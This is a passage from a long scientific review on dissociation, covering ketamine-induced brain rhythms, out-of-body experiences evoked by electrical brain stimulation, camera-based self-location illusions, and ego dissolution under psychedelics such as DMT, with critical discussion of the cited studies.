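The main weakness of this evidence is that the tissue was epileptic. Vesuna and colleagues acknowledge that similar stimulation does not cause dissociation in people whose posteromedial cortex is not epileptic. They think this is because rapid pulses don't start the slow rhythm in healthy tissue.

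### Criticism of the rhythm theory

Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas (2021), in *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms*, admired the study but doubted that a slow rhythm in one region underlies dissociation. They noted that the doctors had stimulated the patient at 50 Hz, so slow stimulation was evidently not necessary to cause dissociation. One could reasonably reply that rapid pulses may set off a slow rhythm in epileptic tissue, but this is a conjecture. A better test would be to stimulate the deep posteromedial cortex of healthy people at about 3 Hz, which Vesuna's team listed as future work.

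They also objected to the dose, estimating that 25 mg/kg in a mouse corresponds to about 2–3 mg/kg in a person, whereas studies of dissociation in people typically use less than 1 mg/kg. According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026), people dissociate strongly at roughly 0.5–1 mg/kg into a vein and become unresponsive at roughly 1–2 mg/kg. By that conversion, the mice with the rhythm had received enough to anaesthetise a person. Yet they were walking around, and mice lost the reflex to turn upright only at 200 mg/kg. Conversions between species are too rough to settle the matter, so looking for the rhythm in people on low doses is more useful.

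Tian, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol*, studied ten people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. Just before surgery to remove the electrodes, the patients received a low dose of ketamine and answered a shortened version of the CADSS. Their answers were consistent with dissociation. Ketamine increased the power of 3–4 Hz activity by 2.05 and 1.00 decibels in two parts of the posteromedial cortex, and by 2.90 decibels in a part of the frontal cortex. The rhythm therefore seems to be less localised in people than in mice.

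Yokoyama and Kim (2026), in *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy*, describe this as a correlation between the rhythm and subjective dissociation. That is too strong, because the recordings show that both occurred after ketamine, not that patients with a stronger rhythm felt more detached.

### The same test in mice and people

The mouse experiments have a more basic problem. A mouse that doesn't lick its burnt paw may be detached from its pain, or it may feel less pain. Vesuna and colleagues themselves note that dissociation in people is a self-reported state, and that no experimental technique can fully define the experience.

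Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, narrowed this gap by giving mice and people the same test. Kauvar was also a lead author of the 2020 study. The researchers directed puffs of air at the eye. Both species blinked immediately and then kept their eyes partly closed for a while. People described the puffs as unpleasant. On ketamine, people still blinked and noticed the puffs, but they closed their eyes for less time afterwards and mostly stopped finding the puffs unpleasant. The higher a person's dissociation score, the more ketamine reduced the later eye closure. In mice, both ketamine and PCP also reduced the later eye closure.

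The human participants with implanted electrodes usually received the standard antidepressant dose of ketamine, 0.5 mg/kg. Everyone who scored above 10 on the CADSS developed slow oscillations, which were especially noticeable in the posteromedial cortex. People with high scores also tended to have them at a larger share of their recording sites than people with low scores.

These findings largely resolve the objection about dose, and they make the mouse behaviour easier to interpret, because people who behaved the same way could describe what they felt. The findings are less specific about the rhythm, since "slow" here meant anything below 10 Hz, a much wider band than the 1–3 Hz seen in mice. Reduced emotion is also only one part of dissociation, so the results don't show whether a mouse that no longer minds a puff of air also feels separate from its body.

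The same experiments suggested a broader mechanism. With or without ketamine, the signal from each puff spread quickly through the brain. Normally some of the activity then persisted, and this lasting activity accompanied the emotional reaction. On ketamine the activity faded sooner, and the sites that usually sustained it were less strongly coupled to each other. The researchers think activity must last long enough, across enough of the brain, for an emotion to build up. The slow rhythm might weaken the coupling, but ketamine could also weaken it in other ways.

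### Other regions involved in dissociation

Grent-'t-Jong and colleagues also argued that the human evidence points to more than one brain region. Brain scans of people with dissociative symptoms show differences across a large network, and scalp recordings have linked dissociation on ketamine to brain-wide changes in alpha waves, which are faster than the rhythm found in mice.

The alpha evidence is hard to interpret because, as Chauhan and Khan note, alpha power also falls when doctors add ketamine to another anaesthetic. The drop may therefore reflect the drug's general effect more than dissociation itself. Scalp electrodes also can't detect the deep posteromedial rhythm, so a scalp study that doesn't find it is weak evidence against it. Most of the direct evidence for the rhythm has to come from people who already have electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy.

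Brain scans of healthy people do support a role for other regions. Kaldewaij, Salamone and colleagues (2024), in *Ketamine reduces the neural distinction between self- and other-produced affective touch*, gave 30 people ketamine in one session and a placebo in another. In the scanner, participants stroked their own forearm or an experimenter stroked it. Every participant's dissociation score was higher on ketamine than on the placebo, by 1 to 39 points.

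With the placebo, the brain responded more strongly to the experimenter's touch than to the participants' own touch. Ketamine reduced this difference in the right temporoparietal cortex, mainly by weakening the response to the experimenter's touch. Participants could still detect light touches about as well as before. As in the hot-plate and air-puff tests, basic sensation remained, but something about how it related to the person changed. The affected area extended towards the temporoparietal junction, where electrical stimulation can induce out-of-body experiences.

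### When propofol strengthens the rhythm

Another criticism was that the rhythm might reflect a lower level of consciousness, with dissociation merely accompanying it. Grent-'t-Jong and colleagues pointed out that 3–4 Hz activity also occurs in absence seizures, in which people lose awareness for up to ten seconds.

After ketamine, Tian and colleagues' patients received propofol, an anaesthetic that strengthens the effects of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical messenger. In the seven patients whose recordings the researchers could analyse, propofol increased 3–4 Hz power further, by 6 to 25 decibels in most regions, including the posteromedial cortex. If the rhythm were enough to cause dissociation, the patients should have become even more dissociated, but the researchers detected dissociation only after ketamine, not after propofol.

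Their explanation is that propofol also hyperpolarises the neurons and so starts the same pacemaker, but makes people unconscious, which overrides any dissociation. This is plausible, but unconscious patients can't answer a questionnaire, so the comparison can't show what they experienced, if anything. It does show that the rhythm alone isn't enough to produce dissociation that a person can report.

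The rhythm also occurs with drugs that are not dissociative. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* covers an imaging study in mice in which ketamine, propofol and the anaesthetic gas isoflurane all strengthened 1.5–2.5 Hz activity in the retrosplenial cortex, more than in the regions for movement, touch or vision. It also covers a study of rats in which ketamine's effects seemed to depend on the dose. At the lowest dose that made the rats unresponsive, their brains still reacted to stimulation in a complex way. At twice that dose, the reactions became simpler, and slow activity in the posteromedial cortex increased relative to fast activity.

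Slow activity in this region can therefore accompany feeling detached and, at higher doses, probably a loss of consciousness. The rhythm most plausibly contributes to dissociation when the rest of the brain can still support experience.

### Dreaming under anaesthesia

Researchers studying higher doses have to distinguish three things that normally occur together. Chauhan and Khan define consciousness as any subjective experience, connectedness as experience of the surroundings, and responsiveness as visible reaction. A dreaming person is conscious but neither connected nor responsive, a state researchers call disconnected consciousness.

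Responsiveness can be misleading as a sign of consciousness even without ketamine. During surgery, doctors often give patients a drug that paralyses the muscles. In the isolated forearm technique, they keep that drug out of one arm, so a patient who hears a request can still move the hand. The review describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 apparently unconscious patients responded to a command at some point. The results varied a lot between studies and only seven were randomised, so the true rate is uncertain, but some patients who seem unconscious can evidently hear and understand.

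Ketamine tends to give patients vivid experiences and little contact with the room. In an experiment that compared three anaesthetics, everyone who woke from ketamine described long, vivid dreams that had nothing to do with their surroundings. Nobody reported such dreams after propofol or xenon. All three drugs made people unresponsive, so an observer at the bedside could not have told who was dreaming.

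While the participants were unresponsive, the researchers also applied a magnetic pulse to the head and recorded how the brain's response spread. Under propofol the response was simple and stayed local, under xenon it spread widely but was repetitive, and under ketamine it was almost as varied as in someone awake. People also have dreams and hallucinations while waking up from ketamine, and a report given afterwards can't show when the dream took place. The recordings make it more likely that the participants were already having experiences while they were unresponsive.

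Like propofol and the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane, ketamine weakens signals from the frontal to the parietal cortex and mostly spares signals in the other direction. Chauhan and Khan suggest that this weakening reflects lost contact with the environment, which would explain why it occurs with ketamine even though people go on dreaming. They caution that the evidence doesn't show that every unresponsive patient on ketamine is conscious. The rat study supports this caution, since the brain's responses became simpler at the higher dose.

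During a vivid dream under ketamine, the body is still but the cortex remains active, and its responses to stimulation can be nearly as complex as in someone awake. Such a dream is therefore not an example of experience in an inactive brain.

### What a missing report can mean

A person who reports nothing after propofol may have had no experience, or may have had one that they didn't remember. Some anaesthetics interfere with memory separately from their other effects. With etomidate, for example, one type of GABA receptor in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, contributes to the drug's amnesia but doesn't account for most of its sedation.

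Anaesthetics can cause forgetting, so people who report nothing after propofol may still have had experiences. A dream report after ketamine is therefore stronger evidence that someone had an experience than the lack of a report after propofol is that they had none. Even the ketamine reports may be incomplete, since the drug can leave gaps in memory.

Measurements made during anaesthesia help because they don't rely on what the person remembers. Under propofol, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is simple, which fits the view that there was little or no experience to forget. But researchers trust this measure largely because it agrees with what people say when they can report. If a drug allowed experience but prevented memory of it, researchers who calibrated the measure on later reports would count people given that drug as unconscious.

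## Out-of-body experiences and how the brain locates the self

Most of the esketamine patients who felt changes in their bodies did not feel that they had left their bodies. An OBE also changes where the person seems to be. Researchers who try to explain OBEs divide the ordinary feeling of being someone in a body into parts, then look for cases in which a seizure, an electric current or a drug alters some parts but not others.

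### The parts of the experience

Four parts matter most for OBEs. In a 2023 review of brain stimulation, Dary, Lenggenhager and colleagues, in *Neural bases of the bodily self as revealed by electrical brain stimulation*, define them roughly like this:

- Self-location is the feeling of occupying a particular place.
- First-person perspective is the point from which the person seems to see the world.
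- Body ownership is the feeling that a body and its limbs are one's own.
- Agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions.

They add a fifth part, the perceived size, shape and weight of the body, which changes in many of the same patients. Normally the parts agree so well that people don't notice they are separate.

Blanke and Thut (2006), in *Inducing out-of-body experiences*, set three conditions for an out-of-body experience. The person feels located outside the body, seems to see the world from a raised position, and sees their own body from there. The sense of agency usually moves too, so the floating self seems to do the thinking and acting. People still recognise the body below as theirs but no longer feel that they inhabit it.

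| Experience | Felt location | Visual perspective | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBE | Outside the body, usually above it | From the outside location | Recognises the body but doesn't feel inside it | With the floating self |
| Autoscopy | Inside the body | From the body's own eyes | Normal | Normal |
| Heautoscopy | Usually the body, sometimes two places at once | Alternates between two positions, or comes from both | Uncertain | The double may seem to act by itself |
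| Depersonalisation | Inside the body | From the body's own eyes | Weakened | Often weakened |

Heautoscopy is an intermediate state between autoscopy and an OBE. Depersonalisation differs from all three because the person sees no double.

Some evidence suggests that these states involve different parts of the brain. *Depersonalization‐ and derealization‐like phenomena of epileptic origin* links depersonalisation during seizures to the premotor cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that combines signals from the body. The sense of where one is and the perspective one has seem to depend more on areas further back.

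Weiler, Acunzo and colleagues, in *Exploring the transformative potential of out-of-body experiences* (2024), define OBEs more loosely than Blanke and Thut, counting any feeling of existing without a physical body. They also treat ego dissolution as a basic feature of OBEs, which seems too strong, since someone looking down from a ceiling still has a point of view. The definition affects how common OBEs appear to be. Weiler's team estimates that roughly 15 percent of people have had one, while surveys of the general population often give 10 percent. Waelti's roll onto the floor beside his bed would count as an OBE under the looser definition, but perhaps not under Blanke and Thut's, since he described neither a raised view nor seeing his own body.

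### One electrode in Geneva

Blanke, Ortigue and Landis (2002), in *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions*, reported that they could repeatedly produce an OBE in a woman with epilepsy by passing a current through one spot in her right angular gyrus, a fold of cortex at the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ). Surgeons had placed electrodes on her brain to find where her seizures began.

What she felt depended on the current and on where she was looking:

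| Current | Where she looked | What she experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.5 mA | Not specified | Sensations of balance and movement, such as sinking or falling |
| 3.5 mA | Straight ahead | An OBE lasting about two seconds |
| 4.0–4.5 mA | At her outstretched arms or legs | The limb seemed to get shorter |
| 4.0–4.5 mA | At her bent arms or legs | The limb seemed to move |

With her eyes closed, she had neither an OBE nor a limb illusion, but her upper body seemed to move towards her legs. Gaze and current both varied, so the table does not show that stronger currents simply cause stranger experiences.

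The doctors induced the OBE three times, and she described the same thing each time. She felt she was floating about two metres above the bed, close to the ceiling. "I am looking down at my legs," she said. She saw the table, the window and the three other people in the room from above, but she saw only the legs and lower trunk of her own body. She had never had an OBE before.

The Geneva case is better evidence than the older ones. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated a patient who cried out, "Oh God! I am leaving my body". But the electrode was inside the region where the patient's seizures started, and the current set off a seizure with mental confusion. Penfield also recorded too little to show whether the patient saw anything from outside the body. The Geneva patient's seizures began in the right amygdala, some distance from the electrode. Her brain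 scan was normal, and she stayed fully conscious.

The experimenters chose when to send the current, and the experience began and ended with it, so it is hard to deny that activity around the electrode caused the OBE. Closing her eyes prevented the experience, which makes more sense if the OBE was the brain's attempt to combine what she saw with what she felt, since without vision it had one less signal to combine. Someone who believes that minds leave bodies could still say that the current released her mind for two seconds, but then it would be odd that closing her body's eyes prevented the experience.

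### Six patients and two failures

*Out-of-body experience and autoscopy of neurological origin* (Blanke, Landis and colleagues, 2004) described six neurological patients, including the woman from the 2002 report. Three had OBEs and four had autoscopy or heautoscopy. One patient is in both groups because their experiences changed after surgery.

The cases vary a good deal. One woman felt herself rise above a green meadow, where strangers stood around her body, until the ground looked like a map in a geography book. Another woke and felt that she was at the ceiling. After surgeons removed part of the tissue causing her seizures, she had a new experience in which she saw herself from behind while also seeing the wall in front of her. When asked where she was, she said, "I am at both positions at the same time".

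A man felt himself rise into the air with his chair and then saw a second body come out of the first. Another man saw himself, ten years younger and in different clothes, standing behind a nurse. This double then started a fight with the staff. The last patient, a woman, saw only a flat, expressionless picture of her own face and chest about a metre in front of her, as if in a mirror.

All three OBE patients felt that they were flying or floating. The patient with the mirror image reported no sensations of movement, and the three with heautoscopy reported varied ones, such as rotation, rising or falling. Scans and recordings showed damaged or abnormally active tissue that included the angular gyrus in five of the six patients. The sixth patient's tests were normal.

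Blanke and colleagues attribute these patterns to two failures in how the brain combines information about the body. This information comes from touch, vision, the muscles and joints (which indicate posture), and the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear. The signals normally agree closely, and the brain can ignore one that doesn't fit. If a conflict is strong and lasts, the brain may form two representations of the body instead of one.

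The two failures have different effects:

- When touch, posture and vision fail to combine, the person sees their body in one place and feels it in another. This produces a double.
- When the balance signals fail to fit the visual scene, the person misjudges which way is up and where they are in the room. This raises the point of view and turns it to face downwards.

On this theory, autoscopy occurs when the brain receives conflicting signals about the body but balance is disturbed little or not at all. Heautoscopy occurs when the balance disturbance is unstable, and an OBE occurs when it is strong.

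Independent evidence supports the idea that balance problems can turn a person's view upside down. Astronauts in weightlessness sometimes feel that they have suddenly flipped over, and some patients with brain damage see the whole room upside down. The part of the cortex most involved in balance is also at the TPJ and the neighbouring posterior insula, which is folded deep inside the side of the brain. In the Geneva patient, weaker currents at the OBE site caused sensations of balance and movement.

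The theory goes beyond the evidence from the six patients. Blanke's team say in their summary that both failures are necessary for autoscopy as well as for OBEs, but they later allow that the balance problem may be absent in autoscopy. The later claim fits their data better, though only one patient had simple autoscopy. They also treat all three OBE patients as having been lying down, but one could not remember her position and said that her seizures occurred in any posture. Balance disturbances are common in people who never have an OBE, so they are at most part of the cause.

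The combined map of the patients' brains is also approximate. The researchers transferred everyone's damaged areas onto the left hemisphere of one patient, so the map shows where the areas overlap but not which side they came from. Blanke and Thut gathered 13 published cases of OBEs from damage or abnormal activity in a limited area of the brain, and only two involved the left side. Surgeons have since evoked a similar experience from the left hemisphere of a woman who was awake during a brain tumour operation, so the right hemisphere is probably involved more often but not essential.

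Better support comes from a task that does not involve damage. Healthy people imagined themselves in the position of a drawn human figure and judged whether its marked hand was the left or right. Figures facing the viewer, which require roughly the change of viewpoint that people describe in OBEs, activated the TPJ on both sides more strongly and for longer than figures seen from behind. In a patient whose OBEs came from seizures at the TPJ, the task activated the seizure area.

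*Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* describes another test, in which researchers passed a weak current through volunteers' scalps over the right TPJ. The volunteers became worse at imagining another person's point of view. The review also stresses that little of the evidence on the bodily self comes from interventions like this one, and that most of it consists of correlations between experiences and brain scans.

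### Floating without leaving the body

More recent work points to a second area, the anterior precuneus, part of the posteromedial cortex. In 2018 the Stanford neurologist Josef Parvizi met a patient who lost coordination and felt cut off from himself during seizures, which Parvizi's team traced to this area. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self*, earlier attempts to alter the physical sense of self by stimulating the surrounding region had failed.

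The team then found eight more patients with electrodes in the anterior precuneus whose seizures began elsewhere. In *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023), Dian Lyu, Parvizi and colleagues reported that in all nine patients, stimulating specific sites there changed how the body felt and where it seemed to be.

Parvizi described the effects in Goldman (2023), *Where in the brain is my sense of self?* Stimulation on the right gave people a relatively pleasant feeling of floating, while stimulation on the left gave them a less pleasant feeling of falling. Parvizi does not know why the sides differ. Three of the nine people clearly felt depersonalised, in a way that resembled taking psychedelics.

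None of the patients had an OBE. They still felt that they were inside their bodies, and none saw themselves from above. The title of Hamilton's (2023) report, *Scientists have found part of the brain that triggers out of body experiences*, is therefore misleading. The result is useful because it separates two parts of the experience, where the body seems to be in the room and where the person sees from. Stimulation changed only the first. In the same report, the neuroscientist Christophe Lopez suggests that the anterior precuneus is a hub for signals from the inner ear. If so, stimulating it may cause something like the balance failure, one of the two failures Blanke describes, without the conflict that makes people see a double.

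This appears at first to contradict Vesuna and colleagues' remark that such stimulation does not cause dissociation when the posteromedial cortex is not epileptic, because eight of Parvizi's nine patients had seizures that started outside that region.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams stimulated different parts of a large region. In a conference abstract also titled *Causal Evidence for the Processing of Bodily Self in the Anterior Precuneus*, Lyu and Parvizi (2023) report that, of the posteromedial sites, only those in the anterior precuneus produced these changes when stimulated. Those sites also showed no response when patients recalled events from their own lives, which suggests that they have more to do with the body than with memories of oneself. So Vesuna's remark is probably true of the deeper area where ketamine's slow rhythm appeared, but it is wrong for the posteromedial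 cortex as a whole.

The finding also strengthens the objection by Grent-'t-Jong and colleagues that dissociation does not require slow stimulation, because Parvizi's group used 50 Hz too, mostly in tissue where no seizures began. The objection applies mainly to the three patients with clear depersonalisation, since floating or falling differs from the detachment that ketamine causes.

The evidence comes mainly from the patients' own reports, and the neuroscientist Henrik Ehrsson told Scientific American that behavioural tests would be a useful addition. Suggestion seems unlikely to explain much of what they reported, because in Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, patients reported an effect in only 3 of 1,837 trials without current.

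### How rare these effects are

An electrode doesn't generally disturb the sense of self easily, although nine patients out of nine could give that impression. Dary, Lagarde and colleagues (2025), in *Neural bases of the bodily self revealed by electrical brain stimulation*, reviewed the records of 354 people with epilepsy whom doctors had examined with implanted electrodes between 2000 and 2021.

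The doctors gave 11,004 stimulations, and 2,320 of them had a noticeable effect. Only 78 stimulations, in 50 patients (14 percent), disturbed the bodily self. That is 3.3 percent of the stimulations that had an effect and about 0.7 percent of the total. Twenty-nine disturbances involved the body's perceived form, 23 depersonalisation, 17 self-location and 15 agency. These add up to more than 78, so some patients must have reported more than one kind at once.

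Such a series is the best available guide to how often these effects occur. The 2023 review by Dary and colleagues covered 221 patients but included only articles that reported a disturbance, so it can show where the effects arise but not how common they are. It found that only stimulation of the parietal cortex could disturb all five components of the bodily self. Even in this selected group, the review describes full OBEs as very rare.

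The rate is low partly because doctors place electrodes where they suspect seizures, and many of those places have little to do with the bodily self, and partly because the relevant sites are small. The 2026 study by Lyu and colleagues covered 660 sites in the precuneus and the neighbouring cingulate cortex of 63 people. Stimulation caused complex bodily experiences at 12.7 percent of these sites. These included floating and depersonalisation, but also a sense of foreboding combined with a determination to persevere.

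Sites where electrical stimulation caused an experience were often only millimetres from sites where it had no effect. The difference lay partly in their connections, since stimulating sites without a strong link to the posterior insula tended to cause no experience. The brain is therefore unlikely to have a single "self centre". Stimulation probably disturbs the bodily self by disrupting a network, and it can do so from several places.

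### Moving the self with cameras

All of these patients had a neurological illness, but researchers can also shift self-location in healthy people without intervening directly in the brain. Two experiments from 2007 did this with cameras and video headsets.

In an experiment by Bigna Lenggenhager, Blanke, Metzinger and a colleague, a camera filmed each volunteer from behind and a headset showed the picture live, so that people saw their own back about two metres in front of them. An experimenter stroked their back with a stick. When the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, people tended to feel that the body ahead was theirs. The experimenters then blindfolded them, moved them, and asked them to return to where they had been standing. They ended up too far forward, towards where they had seen the body. The effect was weaker when the picture lagged behind the touch.

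In the other experiment, Ehrsson had volunteers sit in a chair and also see their own back from behind, through cameras. He touched each person's chest with a rod, out of their view, while moving another rod towards a point just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting at the cameras would have been. People felt that they were sitting behind their own body and looking at it as if it were someone else's. When Ehrsson swung a hammer at the empty space below the cameras, their skin conductance rose, a sign of alarm. It rose less when the two rods had moved out of sync.

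In both illusions, people felt that they were where they seemed to see the touch, although one illusion drew them towards the body they saw and the other drew them away from it. This suggests that the brain works out self-location from several signals, and that a false match between vision and touch can shift the result.

People answering questionnaires about illusions may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, so researchers later looked for measures that are harder to fake. In *Keeping in Touch with One's Self*, Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke (2009) attached four small vibrators with lights to people's backs. The participants watched their backs through a headset and quickly indicated whether each vibration was high or low on the back while ignoring the lights. Their responses showed that they mislocated the vibrations towards the body they saw in front of them.

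Imaging also links the illusions to the areas that stimulation had identified. Ehrsson's group found that the anterior precuneus was active when people watched a stranger's body receive touches that matched their own. *An embodied perspective* describes a related experiment in which activity patterns in the left angular gyrus, the right precuneus and both hippocampi predicted whether people felt strongly or weakly that a mannequin's body was their own.

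The volunteers did not have full OBEs. They knew where they really were, and they didn't find themselves looking down from the ceiling. Blanke's theory would predict this, because the experiments create a conflict between vision and touch but leave the balance signals largely undisturbed. A sceptic could say that the illusions are too weak to count as the same thing. An experiment that also disturbed balance would be a fairer test of the theory.

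### Ketamine users and OBEs

Neither the stimulation studies nor the camera experiments involved ketamine, so the evidence connecting the drug to OBEs comes mostly from its users. In an online survey by the psychologist Todd Girard and colleagues, how often people had OBEs and similar experiences was more closely related to how often they had taken ketamine than to their use of other common recreational drugs. Girard suggested in Bower's *Club drug tied to out-of-body sensations* that ketamine disrupts the patterns of brain activity that represent the body and the self as one thing.

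Wilkins, Girard and Cheyne (2012) followed this with a second study, *Anomalous bodily-self experiences among recreational ketamine users*. They started from earlier work on sleep paralysis, in which illusions of movement seemed to be important in how OBEs arise. That would fit both the emphasis Blanke's team put on balance and the floating that many esketamine patients described.

Surveys of this kind can't show that ketamine causes OBEs. The respondents chose to answer an online questionnaire about strange experiences, and many use several drugs. Causation could also run the other way, because some people take ketamine in the hope of an OBE. In interviews for *Journey through the K-hole* (2008), two-thirds of 90 current and former users named OBEs among the drug's most appealing effects, along with visual hallucinations and "melting into the surrounding". People who are prone to OBEs may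 enjoy ketamine more and take it more often.

Placebo-controlled trials avoid this problem, but they usually rely on the narrow CADSS. A trial that collected separate reports of felt location, perspective, ownership and agency would show much more about how ketamine affects the bodily self.

### Metzinger's two body models

Blanke's theory is about which signals fail to combine, while Metzinger tries to explain why the resulting experience feels the way it does. On his account, a person in an OBE has two models of their own body at the same time. One is mainly visual and represents the body lying on the bed. The other contains the feelings of posture and movement, and the person identifies with it. Both belong to a single scene with a single point of view, centred on the second model. The person therefore sees their own body as an object and recognises it, but still feels that they are somewhere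 else.

Metzinger offers an everyday comparison. A passenger who has just caught a train sits down, tired and a little agitated, and watches through the window a train on the other side of the platform. Suddenly the passenger feels their own train begin to move and feels the acceleration build in their body. Two or three seconds later they realise that the other train was moving, and the feeling disappears.

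From vision alone, either train could have been moving. Because the passenger expected to leave soon, the brain settled on the interpretation that the passenger's own train was moving. It then produced a bodily feeling of motion, although nothing had pushed the passenger's body. Metzinger calls this a very rudimentary OBE, but admits that it lacks the most striking part of a full OBE, a stable view of one's own body from outside.

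The account explains several features of OBEs well. They seem real because people don't experience the model as a model. Weiler's team note that many people describe OBEs as "more real" than ordinary life, but on Metzinger's view that reflects how people experience the model, not how accurate it is. The account also explains errors in what people see. One patient saw himself from outside in the clothes he was wearing, but always with combed hair, even when he knew that his hair was a mess, as we would expect if the brain had filled in the picture from memory.

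It also helps to explain why many OBEs happen when people are lying still, falling asleep or under anaesthetic, because the brain then has fewer signals from the body to keep the felt body in its usual place. The marathon runner who saw herself from above the treetops is harder to explain this way, since her legs were sending plenty of signals. Metzinger discusses a proposal by the psychologist Harvey Irwin that could cover her case. Irwin thought that people can also lose touch with their bodies when they get used to a steady sensation and stop attending to it.

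Blanke and Thut write that the floating self rarely has a body of its own, while Metzinger says that people typically feel they have a second, lighter body, as Waelti did. Others report being a ball of light or having no form at all. Metzinger responds that even these people have a located self, though it may have shrunk to a point from which they attend to things. He therefore denies that OBEs are states of disembodiment. His description is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nearly any report of being somewhere would fit it.

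The account also doesn't explain why the second model so often ends up near the ceiling. Explaining that requires either Blanke's balance failure or the psychologist Susan Blackmore's suggestion that the brain is falling back on remembered scenes, which many people picture from above. Metzinger also suggests that OBEs may be a special kind of lucid dream, a dream in which people know they are dreaming. This may be right for people who are half asleep, but the Geneva patient was awake and talking to her doctors.

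Metzinger's account also doesn't narrow the explanatory gap or prove that nothing leaves the body. But unlike the idea of a departing mind, it relies on processes that the stimulation and camera studies give us independent reason to believe in. Seeing the bed, the table and one's own legs from above isn't a serious problem for the account, but accurately perceiving something that the person's senses and memory could not have supplied would be.

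## Ego dissolution and the receptor that psychedelics act on

A person who looks down from the ceiling during an OBE still has a point of view. In ego dissolution even that seems to go, and some people say afterwards that nobody was there to have one. The term dates from the 1950s, when researchers wanted a name for what LSD and mescaline did to some of their volunteers. It has always been vague, because people mean different things by "ego" and "self". Millière (2017), in *Looking for the Self*, separates several things that a person might lose:

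- Self-related thought, or the "narrative self". This is a person's idea of who they are, which draws on their memories, beliefs and attitudes.
- Bodily self-awareness, or the "minimal self". This is the basic feeling of being someone, in a body and in a place.
- The boundary with the world. People who lose it feel that they have merged with the room, or with everything.

Millière suspects that bodily self-awareness and the boundary tend to go together, because both depend on how the brain combines vision, touch, balance and signals from inside the body. But losing the feeling of having a body isn't enough for ego dissolution. Some people have OBEs or dreams in which they have no body, and they don't usually describe these as a loss of self, since they still feel that they are somewhere. He therefore proposes that ego dissolution also involves losing the sense of location. If so, it is related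 to the failures that Blanke's team found behind OBEs, except that the brain gives the self no location instead of the wrong one.

Millière also statistically analysed thousands of accounts that drug users had posted on the website Erowid. About 7 percent of the accounts of psilocybin mushrooms, LSD, DMT, ayahuasca, 5-MeO-DMT, salvia and ketamine described ego dissolution. Many writers also felt that they were dying, and some couldn't recognise themselves in a mirror. People choose whether to post on Erowid, so the figure doesn't reliably show how often ego dissolution happens. Many of the laboratory studies that Millière reviewed measured ego dissolution with a single statement, such as "I experienced a disintegration of my self or ego", and left participants to decide what it meant.

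### What people on DMT describe

The interviews in *Micro-phenomenology of immersion and perceived presences under DMT* (2026) gave much more detail. Twenty-three people received 20 mg of intravenous DMT while lying blindfolded in a scanner, and were interviewed afterwards. The researchers sorted their descriptions into 125 categories, most of which concern how the experience was organised, such as whether people saw a space or only felt it, and whether they were inside it or looking in.

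Eleven people lost all awareness of their bodies. People in this state could still feel that they were inside a three-dimensional place, which supports Millière's view that body awareness and a sense of location can be separated. In about a third of the interviews, self and surroundings became hard to tell apart or fused completely. For some people, this happened because sight and touch blended until they felt what they saw. One of them said, "I became the experience". Others lost the sensations that normally distinguish the self from its surroundings. "It wasn't a place," said a participant who remembered no sights or sensations from that moment. There is no answer to whether such a person was inside or outside the scene.

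In 17 interviews, people also met beings that seemed to have minds. One was a monkey two storeys tall. Others had no visible form, and people only felt that someone was there. These beings appeared only after or together with bodily effects, sights or sounds, and a sense of three-dimensional space. A theory that explained them purely by activity in brain areas for social perception would therefore be incomplete.

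This ordering comes from people's memories, and the researchers found it by comparing 21 timelines by eye. A second coder, using categories the first had already written, agreed closely with the first about which ones applied. This shows that other people can apply the categories, but another team might have drawn them differently.

### Remembering that there was no self

If someone remembers that "there was no self," it is unclear whose memory it is. Whether the self can be absent from experience matters in philosophy because many authors hold that a conscious person is always at least minimally aware of themselves. One genuine case of consciousness without any self-awareness would refute this view.

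Reports of ego dissolution look like such cases. People who write about it often avoid the word "I", and one who had taken psilocybin mushrooms wrote, "There existed no one, not even me". Yet they remember the state as a conscious one.

Millière considers two ways of defending the principle against these reports. The first is that the drug may remove only the narrative self, so that people can't think about who they are but still experience sights and sounds in the ordinary way. The second is that the drug may only add a feeling of alienation. Some people with schizophrenia feel that a thought in their mind belongs to someone else, but the thought still occurs to them and they are aware of it. Similarly, an experience might feel like nobody's while being as much the person's own as any other.

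He finds both defences less convincing than the simpler view that people lose a minimal kind of self-awareness. If they lost only the narrative self, it would be odd for them also to lose track of their bodies and where they are. People who report ego dissolution also tend to say that the first-person aspect was missing, not that it felt foreign. These answers are reasonable, but they assume that people can describe this state accurately, which a defender of the principle doubts.

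A living person with a working brain could go through a state with no sense of self and later report it truthfully. To remember the state, they need a trace of it in their brain, but the state need not have included a feeling of being that person. Similarly, someone can remember a dream and realise only after waking that it had no sound. So a further objection, that someone must have been present to notice that the self was missing, seems wrong.

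The same reasoning also weakens the reports as evidence. If people infer that the self was absent because they can't find it in the memory, the memory may have failed to preserve a faint background feeling. Millière compares the sense of self to quiet music that people notice only when it stops. If that is right, someone might well notice the moment of loss, and the report would be more than an inference. The reports are good evidence that self-awareness can shrink greatly, but weaker evidence that it can vanish, because a person with a trace of it left would probably give the same report.

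### Blocking the receptor

Researchers can use ketanserin, a blood-pressure medicine, to prevent most of this experience in people who have swallowed a full dose of a psychedelic. LSD binds to several serotonin receptors and, less strongly, to dopamine receptors. Ketanserin binds to one of these serotonin receptors, 5-HT2A, without activating it, and so keeps LSD from activating it.

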